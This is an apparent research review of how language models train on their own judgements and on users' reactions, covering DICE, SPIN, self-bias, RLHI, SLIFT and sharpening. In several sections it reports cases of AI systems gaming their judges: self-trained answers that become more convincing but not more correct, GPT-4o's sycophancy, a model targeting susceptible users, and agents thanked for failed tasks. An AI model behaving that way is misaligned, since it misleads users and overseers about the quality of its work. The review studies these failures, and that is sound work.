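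Without these corrections, the implicit reward was no better a judge than the judging prompt. One round of DICE with neither the length penalty nor the old pairs brought Zephyr's win rate to only 13.3%, compared with 15.4% after one round with the judging prompt. Adding the length penalty alone raised the win rate to 18.9%, so the penalty accounts for most of the gain. Its strength also matters, since doubling it cut answers to 876 characters and the win rate to 14.4%.

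On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time. A separate reward model trained on the same preferences agreed 62.4% of the time, and one trained on about nine times as many pairs agreed 65.6%. The implicit reward's advantage may be limited to a model's own answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues accept that separate reward models do better across a wider range of tasks when preference data is plentiful. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) addresses the weaknesses of implicit rewards.

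DICE also needs a good first round of DPO, because a poor implicit reward can make the process collapse. In these experiments the first round used GPT-4's preferences from UltraFeedback, so the later rounds extended a stronger model's judgements to new answers.

### SPIN: always preferring the reference answer

Another way to avoid a judge is to decide in advance which answer wins. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents SPIN, which always treats the reference answer from an existing fine-tuning dataset as the winner and the model's own answer to the same prompt as the loser. Training uses essentially the DPO loss, with the previous round's model as the starting model.

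For example, one prompt was a question about how most commuters travel in Southampton. The reference answer included a disclaimer about having no current data and suggested buses. The model's answer gave precise percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking, probably all invented. After one round of SPIN, the model described the options without the percentages.

The method stops by itself once the model writes answers just as the authors of the reference answers do. Suppose that it has reached this point, and training then tries to favour one kind of answer over another by a reward gap of $g$. Both answers in a pair now come from the same distribution, so the favoured kind wins half of the time and loses half of the time. The average loss is

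$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(g) - \log\sigma(-g)\big]$$

The loss is 0.69 when $g$ is 0 and 1.13 when $g$ is 2. Any preference increases the loss, so it is best to leave the model unchanged. Chen, Deng and colleagues also prove the converse, that some setting of the training penalty still allows progress as long as the model's answers differ from the reference answers. Both results assume that the model can match the reference answers.

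Using 50,000 prompts, SPIN raised the average score of a fine-tuned Mistral 7B on six standard tests from 58.1 to 63.2 in four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points and the second 1.3, and later gains approached zero. Continuing supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset instead added less than 1%. After two rounds, the SPIN model scored higher than a version trained with DPO on 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4.

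SPIN always treats the model's answer as worse than the reference answer, even when it is better. Training therefore cannot reward the model's own habits, but the quality of the reference answers limits how much the model can improve. The theory describes these as human answers, but in the experiments they came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models. The results therefore show a small model catching up with a stronger one, and are not evidence that a model can surpass its reference data.

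### Does a judge reward its own habits?

A model that prefers a certain style may write in that style, give it high scores and then learn to use it even more. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, call the tendency to overrate one's own output self-bias and measure it as

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\text{model's score}_i - \text{true score}_i\big)$$

The main test was translation from less widely used languages. A perfect translation scored 0, and each major error took off 5 points and each minor error 1, down to a minimum of −25. Each model translated a sentence, criticised its translation and rewrote it up to ten times. It kept a rewrite only if it gave the new version a higher score.

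A human annotator scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from each of three models before and after the ten rounds. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 points to 14.6, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations had not measurably improved. One sentence should have described four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic, but GPT-4 described four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes. Both GPT-4 and the annotator scored this translation −11. Two rewrites later, it had the same errors, and "he added" had become "he elaborated". The annotator still scored it −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

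Xu and colleagues also tested the selection step of self-rewarding. Three open models wrote several translations of each sentence and picked the one they scored highest. The researchers used BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference, as a proxy for the true score.

| Translations to choose from | DeepSeek-MoE | Mixtral | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
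| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Part of this increase would occur with any unreliable judge. If 32 translations are equally good and the scores contain random errors, the top score goes to whichever translation the judge overrates most. The same effect helps explain the results of the ten rounds of rewriting, because the models kept only the versions they scored higher.

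Another experiment gives better evidence that models favor text in their own style. Xu and colleagues took translations from a different system, which GPT-4 and Gemini scored too low on average. They then asked each model to rewrite the translations in its own words, without asking for improvements. The rewritten versions were less accurate than the originals, but all the models overrated them more.

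Xu and colleagues did not train any model on the selected translations. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer GSM8K problems and judge their own answers without a key. Zhou then trained the models with DPO on the accepted and rejected answers. The answer format suppressed the models' reasoning to leave plenty of room for error. After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model approved 93.8% of its answers, up from 71.6%, but its accuracy was 20.2%, compared with 20.9% before.

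The number of wrong answers had barely changed, but they had become more convincing. Judges from other model families accepted more of them too. Even when Zhou required three different models to approve each answer, 55% of the wrong answers passed, up from 44%. In a control experiment that used an answer key instead of the judge, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's approval rate did not inflate.

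This is the clearest failure of self-judging, but it comes from an artificially weak model. The gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, since a judge cannot overrate a correct answer. When the same model could reason before answering and was right about 84% of the time, the gap was only 8.6 points. Self-judging is therefore riskiest on tasks where a model often fails, which is also where training could help most.

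### Anchors, length limits and better judges

Feedback from outside the model reduces the bias most directly. When Xu and colleagues replaced the models' own criticism with feedback from a tool that could see a reference translation, the translations improved from round to round. The feedback gave only the location, type and severity of each error, so the models still had to work out the corrections. GPT-4's sentence about the rats became one about four-month-old mice that had been diabetic, and its human score rose to −1.

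A developer can supplement an outside reward with the model's own judgement. *StraTA* (2026) describes agents that receive a reward for completing a task, plus a small one based on their own judgement of individual steps. Measured against GPT-5.5, the accuracy of these judgements rose from 72.6% to 90.1% in the first 50 training steps. A bad judgement does limited harm because success at the task still dominates the reward.

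However, an outside judge can produce worse results than self-judging. In one trial from the meta-rewarding experiments, a separate reward model with 34 billion weights chose the training pairs. After one round, the trained model's win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the 8-billion-weight model judged itself. The researchers suspect that the larger reward model favoured long answers.

Length control removes the judge's preference for longer answers, and the DICE results show how much that can matter. It doesn't correct other biases. The wrong answers that fooled the judge in Zhou's experiment were on average shorter after training, so a length penalty would not have stopped them. Another option is to instruct the judge to ignore irrelevant features. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses a judging prompt that forbids preferences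 based on length or order, but GPT-4 still favoured detailed answers in the PIT experiments after a similar instruction.

For questions with a definite answer, Zhou found it more effective to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. This judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. A judge told only to recompute the solution as part of its check accepted 71.9%, probably because the proposed answer influenced its calculation. When the committed answer served as the reward in training, the judge kept rejecting wrong answers. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem. Here the judge could solve about 93% of the problems the other model got wrong, because only the other model had to answer without reasoning. The method also doesn't help with judging an email, because the judge's own version would differ even from a good draft.

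Updating the judge separately from the answers might prevent the two from drifting together, but leaving the judge unchanged is not enough. A frozen copy of Zhou's original judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards, because training had adapted the answers to it. Meta-rewarding updates the judge, but with verdicts from the same model, and the judge's scores inflated. In their survey of the field, Chen and colleagues discuss a newer proposal in which a model trains its own verifier, and they consider it an open question whether this removes the circularity or only moves it.

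### Beyond a few rounds

Most experiments with self-rewarding are short. In the meta-rewarding comparison, ordinary self-rewarding gained 3.5, 4.5 and 0.6 points in its second, third and fourth rounds. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that DICE stopped improving after three rounds. Zhou continued the GSM8K experiment for five rounds, and the judge's approval rate stayed near 90% while accuracy remained flat. Majority-vote rewards can also make a model collapse, and according to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a higher sampling temperature changes only how fast the collapse happens.

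Longer training is technically possible. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), a model scored its own answers against rubrics for more than 1,200 training steps. Each step is far smaller than a full round of DPO, so the two counts are not comparable. The main measured advantage was efficiency, since self-judging needed 32 GPUs instead of the 64 used with a separate reward model, and computing the rewards took about half as long. These figures show that long runs are practical, but not that the answers keep getting better.

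*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for repeated rounds of self-rewarding training. The reward it analyses is the probability the model assigns to an answer, so the guarantees do not directly apply to a model that scores answers against a rubric.

A reliable judge may not be enough for lasting improvement. *S3Gym* (2026) tested agents that scored their own actions in interactive environments and then learned from the results. Their scores matched the environment's rewards only part of the time, and were less reliable when the reward depended on hidden rules or an opponent's strategy. Agents that judged more accurately did not improve more afterward, and the correlation was weakly negative (−0.23). A score doesn't give an agent reusable rules or new things to try, and the agents needed both to improve.

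## Can a model learn from how users react to its answers?

Users constantly react to a deployed model's answers without being asked for labels, and their reactions could provide the outside check that self-judging lacks. A user who gets the curt draft of the email to Ashley may reply "make it friendlier", from which the developer can learn both that the draft failed and how to fix it.

### What users leave behind

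*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts user feedback on a model's answers into five types. A user may rephrase the request, point out an error and correct it, point out an error without correcting it, ask for something missing, or praise the answer.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimated how common these reactions are. They had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT.

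| User message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% |

After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were further attempts with feedback. They averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for a first request.

These shares are estimates, because such messages are hard for models to classify. When Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand, labels from the smaller GPT-4o mini matched theirs only 49% of the time. The hand labels confirm the general pattern, with more than half of the user messages in later turns containing feedback.

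Users rarely praise answers, and their praise can be misleading. In both collections that Liu and colleagues studied, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were trying to get a model to do something harmful and praised it for not refusing. Rewarding every praised answer would also reward compliance with these harmful requests, so most research on user reactions focuses on corrections and complaints.

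### Rewriting the answer in light of the reply

Jin, Xu and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In its main version, the model receives the request, its own answer and the user's reply, and rewrites the answer. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. The training prompt contains the request but not the reply, so the model learns to give the improved answer without needing feedback first. The prompt also includes a short summary of the user's lasting preferences, which a model writes from earlier conversations.

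The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildChat's user messages, but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama. The users had been reacting to ChatGPT's answers, so some of their complaints probably did not fit Llama's. The researchers used a reward model to remove rewrites that scored lower than the original, and another filter to remove poor-quality pairs.

To separate the effect of the user's reply from the effect of another attempt, the researchers trained a second model on answers that Llama had regenerated without seeing its earlier answer or the reply. The first column of the table shows how often OpenAI's o3, acting as the user, preferred each model's answer to ChatGPT's original.

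| Training | Simulated user | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Answers rewritten from scratch | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Answers rewritten with the user's reply | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

Most of the improvement did not require the user's reply. On AlpacaEval 2, rewriting answers from scratch accounted for 13.8 of the 14.3 points gained. The reply added more in the simulated-user test, 5.7 points. This is plausible because that test uses real users' conversations, while the standard benchmarks consist of single requests without a user history. In a small study, people preferred the RLHI model's answers 72.6% of the time, but the study compared them with answers from Llama without RLHI training, so it does not isolate the value of feedback either.

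Filtering mattered a great deal. Without it, training raised scores by only 2.5 points on the user-based tests and 3.3 on the standard ones. The variety of users also helped. Training on conversations from 1,268 people gave better results than the same amount of data from ten.

RLHI also helped with mathematics and science questions. No public collection of real conversations covers such problems well, so the researchers simulated users who pointed to a faulty step in a solution without correcting it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated feedback was based on errors that human annotators had marked in an existing dataset, so feedback from real users would be less reliable.

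### Comparing probabilities before and after the reply

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to match what it would have produced if given extra information. Here that information is the user's next message, and the method avoids writing a new answer.

Let $x$ be the conversation up to the request, $y$ the model's answer and $o$ the user's reply. The model calculates the probability of each token in its answer twice. The second time, its prompt also contains the reply, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. The score for token $i$ is

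$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO as the answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." The table uses invented probabilities to show how the scores work.

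| Token | Without the reply | With the reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the comma, because that is where the model should have stopped. After "YES, water", the rest of the sentence is predictable with or without the complaint. Training therefore does not penalize "YES" and makes the model more likely to end its answer there. Training on a preference pair would have penalized the whole answer, including the correct part.

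User replies unrelated to the model's answer should produce scores near zero. In one case, a user asked for 27 × 4 after the model wrote an email, and the scores stayed near zero. When a user instead asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received strongly negative scores.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, this training maximises the user's hidden satisfaction. One assumption is that the model follows Bayes' rule in treating the reply as evidence about the answer. This assumption does not fit complaints well, because a complaint about extra words is good evidence that the answer contained them. A model that strictly followed Bayes' rule would then make a wordy answer more probable. The method works because the model takes the reply as an instruction, and the experiments support the method better than the proof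 does.

For the main experiment, the researchers used WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat chosen for user replies that contain feedback. Its 14,000 usable conversations gave about 50,000 combinations of request, answer and reply. The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
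|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B gained most on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 points on the hard prompts, which cover mathematics and programming. Its large gain may be partly due to tuning, since the researchers chose the learning rate on this model and reused it for the others. The other three models' gains of 0.9 to 2.6 points are probably a better estimate of how much the method helps.

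Imitating ChatGPT's old answers did not improve the models. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9. Selecting conversations with feedback helped, but the method depended on this selection less than RLHI did. With 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat, Qwen3-8B still rose to 50.7 on AlpacaEval 2, although it lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts.

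### Is the feedback too noisy to use?

Liu and colleagues doubted that user replies add much. They had GPT-4o mini improve answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch, and compared the results with a reward model. Even when given the complaint, the reward model rated the version written with feedback higher only 48% of the time, and this fell to 19% when it was given only the original request.

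They then did supervised fine-tuning of two older 7-billion-weight models on the new answers. MT-Bench has 80 short two-turn problems, and WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the results for complaints from WildChat.

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
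| Written from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The complaints improved results on the short problems but worsened them on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users in WildBench usually state clearly what they want, so a model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid may follow their requests less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation is at fault. They asked two models to improve answers with and without the user's feedback, then checked whether the new version fixed the problem the user had raised. Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two versions without seeing the feedback. One set of 1,000 answers came from real conversations. Another set consisted of good answers in which they had planted errors. In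 one answer, they deleted the condition from a database command, so that it would erase every user account instead of only the inactive ones.

| Model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge prefers version without | Judge prefers version with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, real | 70% | 89% | 55.4% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, real | 26% | 53% | 51.8% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted | 86.3% | 95.6% | 37.8% | 27.2% |
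| Qwen3-8B, planted | 49.2% | 80.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |

Feedback raised the share of fixed problems in all four cases, but in three of them the judge more often preferred the version written without it. This could be reasonable when both versions had fixed the problem, so the researchers looked only at real conversations where the version with feedback had succeeded and the other had failed. The judge chose the fixed answer in 34% of these conversations for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Versions written without feedback contained more changes of style, which the judge seems to have favored.

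A model judge may also miss the errors that a model cannot find by itself. Gemini 3 Flash picked the correct one of two Qwen answers 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix without help, and 72.2% of the time on problems where it had needed feedback. A model judge is therefore a poor way to measure the value of user replies if those replies supply what models overlook.

Each design has a weakness that favours its conclusion. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured success by whether the new version addressed the feedback, which favours a version whose author had read it. This measure agreed well with human annotators on planted errors, with a kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so it is trustworthy there. On real conversations the kappa was only 0.24, so the increases from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53% are much less certain than the results for planted errors. The researchers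 also trained no models, so they showed that feedback helps to repair an answer but did not test whether training on the repairs gives a better model.

Liu and colleagues did train models, but model judges scored all their results. Judge bias cannot explain everything they found, since their reward model's scores showed no advantage even when its input included the complaint. Their choice of data may explain more. They used all kinds of complaints, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed more than half of the feedback because it would not apply to every user with the same question. Jin, Xu and colleagues also found that unfiltered replies were nearly worthless for training. GPT-4o mini was also stronger than most of the models whose answers had drawn the complaints, so a fresh attempt would already have removed many of the faults.

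The two sets of results are compatible. User replies contain information that models, especially small ones, lack, but a developer has to select the replies carefully and check the results with something other than a model's overall preference. Tests could do this for code. For other tasks, a small human evaluation would be more convincing than another benchmark score.

### What users think but do not write

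A log of messages leaves out most of what users thought of the answers. For *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 participants chatted with one of 20 models about tasks they chose and privately noted why they sent each message and how they felt about each answer. They wrote 10,174 notes on 2,155 conversations.

In one conversation, an inexperienced traveller asked how to prepare for a trip and received a standard checklist. The traveller thought that the checklist was generic and that it ignored the conference they were travelling for, but their next message asked only for a structured breakdown. A model trained on that message might learn to use more headings, when the problem was the missing conference.

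GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could not reliably infer the notes from the conversation. Another model rated the overlap between their guesses and the notes from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. The ratings averaged 2.93 for users' reasons and 2.54 for their reactions.

Users who didn't react to an answer in the chat were often satisfied with it. In their private notes, participants clearly approved of 72% of the answers they commented on, while praise made up only about 1% of the messages in WildChat. But participants also kept many complaints to themselves. The notes contained about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with only 450 in the messages.

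The way people use models may also be changing. In ThoughtTrace, 57% of user messages extended the previous task and only 2.9% tried again or asked for a revision. The two studies used different categories, so the 2.9% is not directly comparable with the 26.5% in WildChat. Such figures depend heavily on whether a researcher counts a message like "now add a budget" as a complaint or as the next step. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which describes a way to adapt a model to one user, notes the same ambiguity.

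The notes were also useful for training. Jin, Li and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B rewrite unsatisfactory answers, guided by either the messages or the notes, and trained it on the resulting pairs. Its style-controlled score on Arena-Hard rose from 22.5% to 43.6% with the messages and to 48.1% with the notes. The notes also revealed more than twice as many bad answers, so their advantage may come as much from the number of answers as from the notes' detail. The team did not compare these results with rewrites from scratch, which had produced most of the Arena-Hard gain in RLHI. Few users would ordinarily write such notes, and writing them may change how people think about an answer.

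### When pleasing users replaces helping them

A user's reaction measures satisfaction at that moment, but people can be satisfied with a bad answer. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps learning from such reactions. Small Qwen3 models worked on tasks during simulated days and trained each night on the attempts that users seemed to have liked. A separate model chose these attempts by reading the users' reactions.

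In one test, the model acted as a customer service agent, and the simulated customers could not see whether it had carried out their request. The separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it kept were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Interpreting reactions better cannot solve this, because the customers did not know that the agent had failed.

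In a shopping test, where users could see what the model had bought, one version of the reaction reader mistook polite remarks such as "thank you for trying" for approval, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night of training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this version, four of five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes for two weeks, but by day 60 they had declined to the level of a model that judged itself. Across 97 two-week runs, a higher share of failures in the training data strongly predicted a worse final result (rank correlation −0.81). The users were simulated and the models had at most 1.7 billion weights, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial assistants.

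A related problem affected real users in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people instead of giving them honest help. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the episode does not prove that the ratings alone were responsible. Thumbs ratings are also more explicit than reactions in conversation, but both reflect whether an answer pleased someone, and OpenAI acknowledged that user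 feedback can favour agreeable answers.

The checks before release failed for a similar reason. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely on the same kinds of signal, including thumbs ratings, so they were unlikely to reveal that the model had become too eager to please. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update based on the trial users' response. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on the 27th and began restoring the previous version on the 28th.

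OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over it even when user trials look good. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target but harder to measure, since a user who followed bad advice may never return to report it.

Training on reactions can also produce a model that treats some users worse than others. According to *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), Williams and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained on user feedback learned to target susceptible users when it could identify them. Average satisfaction would not reveal this if most people still received good answers. The problem persists in newer models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites 2026 research in which AI systems approved of people's actions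 more often than other people did, even unsafe or unethical ones.

### One user's wish and everyone's default

Some feedback applies only to the person who gave it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the model should revise that recipe but not make every future pasta recipe vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to identify such cases, and it classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applying to all users.

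Users' preferences also conflict. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin, Xu and colleagues found that 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers for beginners. Half wanted long, informative answers and 36% wanted concise ones. A single model trained on everyone's replies would tend towards the majority's preferences or a compromise that suits neither group.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose sorting feedback before training on it. Let $V(x)$ be the set of answers that fully satisfy request $x$, and $V(x;c)$ those that also satisfy a piece of feedback $c$. If the two sets are the same, every good answer already meets the feedback, so the feedback is a fix that belongs in the model's default behaviour. If $V(x;c)$ is smaller but not empty, the feedback is a refinement that suits some situations. Any other feedback teaches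 the model nothing about the original request. In one message, a user might correct a factual error (a fix), ask for an analogy from the kitchen (a refinement) and request an unrelated poem (nothing to learn).

The method, SLIFT, then trains two small sets of additional weights. The first learns the fixes through the same kind of self-distillation that Kleine Buening and colleagues use. The second determines from the request and the draft whether a refinement is needed. The original model does the sorting, so if it misclassifies one person's taste as a requirement, that taste can still enter the default.

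A developer can also adapt the model to each user. In RLHI, the simplest way is to put the summary of the user's preferences in the prompt. This raised the trained model's personalisation score from 54.6% to 62.5%, while its score for following instructions fell by one point. A second version of RLHI works without a reply from the user. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model given the summary picks the best and worst for training. Compared with using a reward model without the summary, this improved personalisation by 8.3 points and barely changed scores on standard benchmarks.

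Kleine Buening and colleagues instead updated the weights after each small batch of replies from one simulated user, who liked concise and casual answers. After 50 exchanges, Qwen3-4B's answers beat those of the original model more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. But Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the answers, so the preference was unusually clear and consistent. Real users change their minds, contradict themselves and may steer the model toward unsafe behavior. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish harmless preferences from attempts at manipulation.

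### Whose conversations are they?

Conversations can contain health problems, family disputes and confidential work, and a model trained on them may later reveal some of it. Liu and colleagues warn of this risk and ask others to use their method only for research. Users in the public collections agreed in some form to share their conversations. WildChat users received free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, and ThoughtTrace participants gave informed consent and could withdraw at any time. A company that trains on its customers' ordinary conversations would need comparable consent. Kleine Buening and colleagues also call for transparency and oversight.

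Training a separate set of weights for each user would keep one person's conversations out of the answers that others receive. Training those weights on the user's own phone or laptop would also keep the conversations from the company, which is part of the motivation for Kongsilp's experiments. But the model must be small enough to run on that device, and it learns from only one person's reactions. In Kongsilp's longer runs, there were too few lessons to maintain the improvement, even when the lessons were accurate.

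## Where does the improvement come from, and why does it stop?

PaLM-540B became much better at school mathematics by training on the answers it produced most often for each question, even though a model that trains only on its own outputs receives no new information. This limit follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that says processing data cannot add information. The usual explanation for the improvement is that a model's ordinary answers use only part of the information it already contains.

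### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues, who proposed the strict definition of self-improvement, attribute such gains to what they call sharpening. Models can often judge an answer better than they can produce one. Training can use this judgement to make a model more likely to produce the answers it already rates highly.

Let $r_{\text{self}}(x,y)$ be the score that the original model gives to answer $y$. A fully sharpened model always returns the answer with the highest score:

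$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y\; r_{\text{self}}(x,y)$$

The score can come from a vote or a judging prompt. Huang and colleagues mainly analyse the simplest choice, the log-probability the original model assigns to the whole answer.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the first is A with a probability of 60% or B with 40%. After A, two continuations are equally likely, at 50% each. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%. Greedy decoding starts with A and reaches an answer with a probability of 30%, while the best answer starts with B and has 36%. For long answers, finding the most probable one is intractable in the worst case, although calculating the probability of any given answer is easy. Sharpening does this search during training. Once the best answer has more than half of the probability,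 greedy decoding is certain to find it.

To test the idea, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from each of seven models and kept the most probable one. This was more accurate than a single random sample for every combination of model and task, but it beat greedy decoding only for some. Fine-tuning on the selected answers raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy by 19% on MATH and by 2% on GSM8K, relative to greedy decoding. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best point in each training run. Sharpening helps only where the answers a model finds more probable tend to be better, and in some cases selection backfired. On GSM8K, for example, it favoured short answers from GPT-3.5 that left out useful reasoning.

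### Why the best answer must turn up sometimes

A method that learns from samples cannot select an answer that never appears among them. Huang and colleagues measure this requirement with a coverage coefficient:

$$C = \text{average over questions of } \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}$$

If the best answer has a probability of 1 in 20 on every question, $C$ is 20. If it has a probability of 1 in 2 on half of the questions and 1 in 1,000 on the rest, $C$ is 501, and almost all of that comes from the hard questions.

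The main result is that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $C$. Fine-tuning on the best of many sampled answers comes close to this limit if the model is flexible enough to learn them. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual answers can do better, but only if the possible models have a structure that lets it generalise from one answer to others. Exploration makes highly rated answers easier to find but doesn't make the ratings more accurate.

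A majority vote shows how sharpening can both help and harm. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, the model gives the right one with probability $p$, and three samples vote. The right answer wins with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The vote raises a 60% chance of being right to 64.8% and lowers a 40% chance to 35.2%. The table shows what happens if the model learns to reproduce the vote's results exactly and then votes again.

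| Chance of the right answer (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer starts ahead | 60 | 64.8 | 71.6 | 80.3 | 100 |
| Right answer starts behind | 40 | 35.2 | 28.4 | 19.7 | 0 |

If the right answer is initially the most common one on two thirds of the questions, average accuracy rises from 53.3% towards 66.7%. It then stops rising because all the samples for each question agree, which leaves no differing answers to vote between. Accuracy on the other third of the questions falls even as the average rises. Before training, ten samples for one of those questions would have included the right answer 99.4% of the time, but by the end they would never include it.

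### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can gain from its own judgement. Their generation-verification gap is

$$\text{accuracy of the answers the model accepts} - \text{accuracy of all its answers}$$

If 50% of a model's answers are right, and 58% of those it accepts are right, the gap is 8 points. The relative gap is the improvement on each question divided by the room left for improvement. Here it would be 16%, since 8 is 16% of the remaining 50 points.

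The gap was measured before any training because fine-tuning can raise a score in other ways. In one experiment, two models scored higher after a round of training than the filtered answers they had trained on, but only because they had learned to put their answers in the required format.

For each question, a model from the Qwen, Llama or Yi family wrote 128 answers, then judged its own answers by labelling each one correct or incorrect, scoring each one with reasoning, or comparing them in a knockout tournament. When the models scored answers out of 10, they most often gave a 10, a sign of the same self-bias that affects self-rewarding.

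In mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap with most of these methods, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute, at least when the model gave reasons for its scores. The absolute gap showed no such trend, possibly because better judging and better writing affect it in opposite ways. In tests that paired different models, a stronger judge widened the gap, but a stronger writer narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to detect.

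The gap also depended heavily on the task. The table shows results for three Qwen2 models on trivia questions and 4×4 sudoku puzzles.
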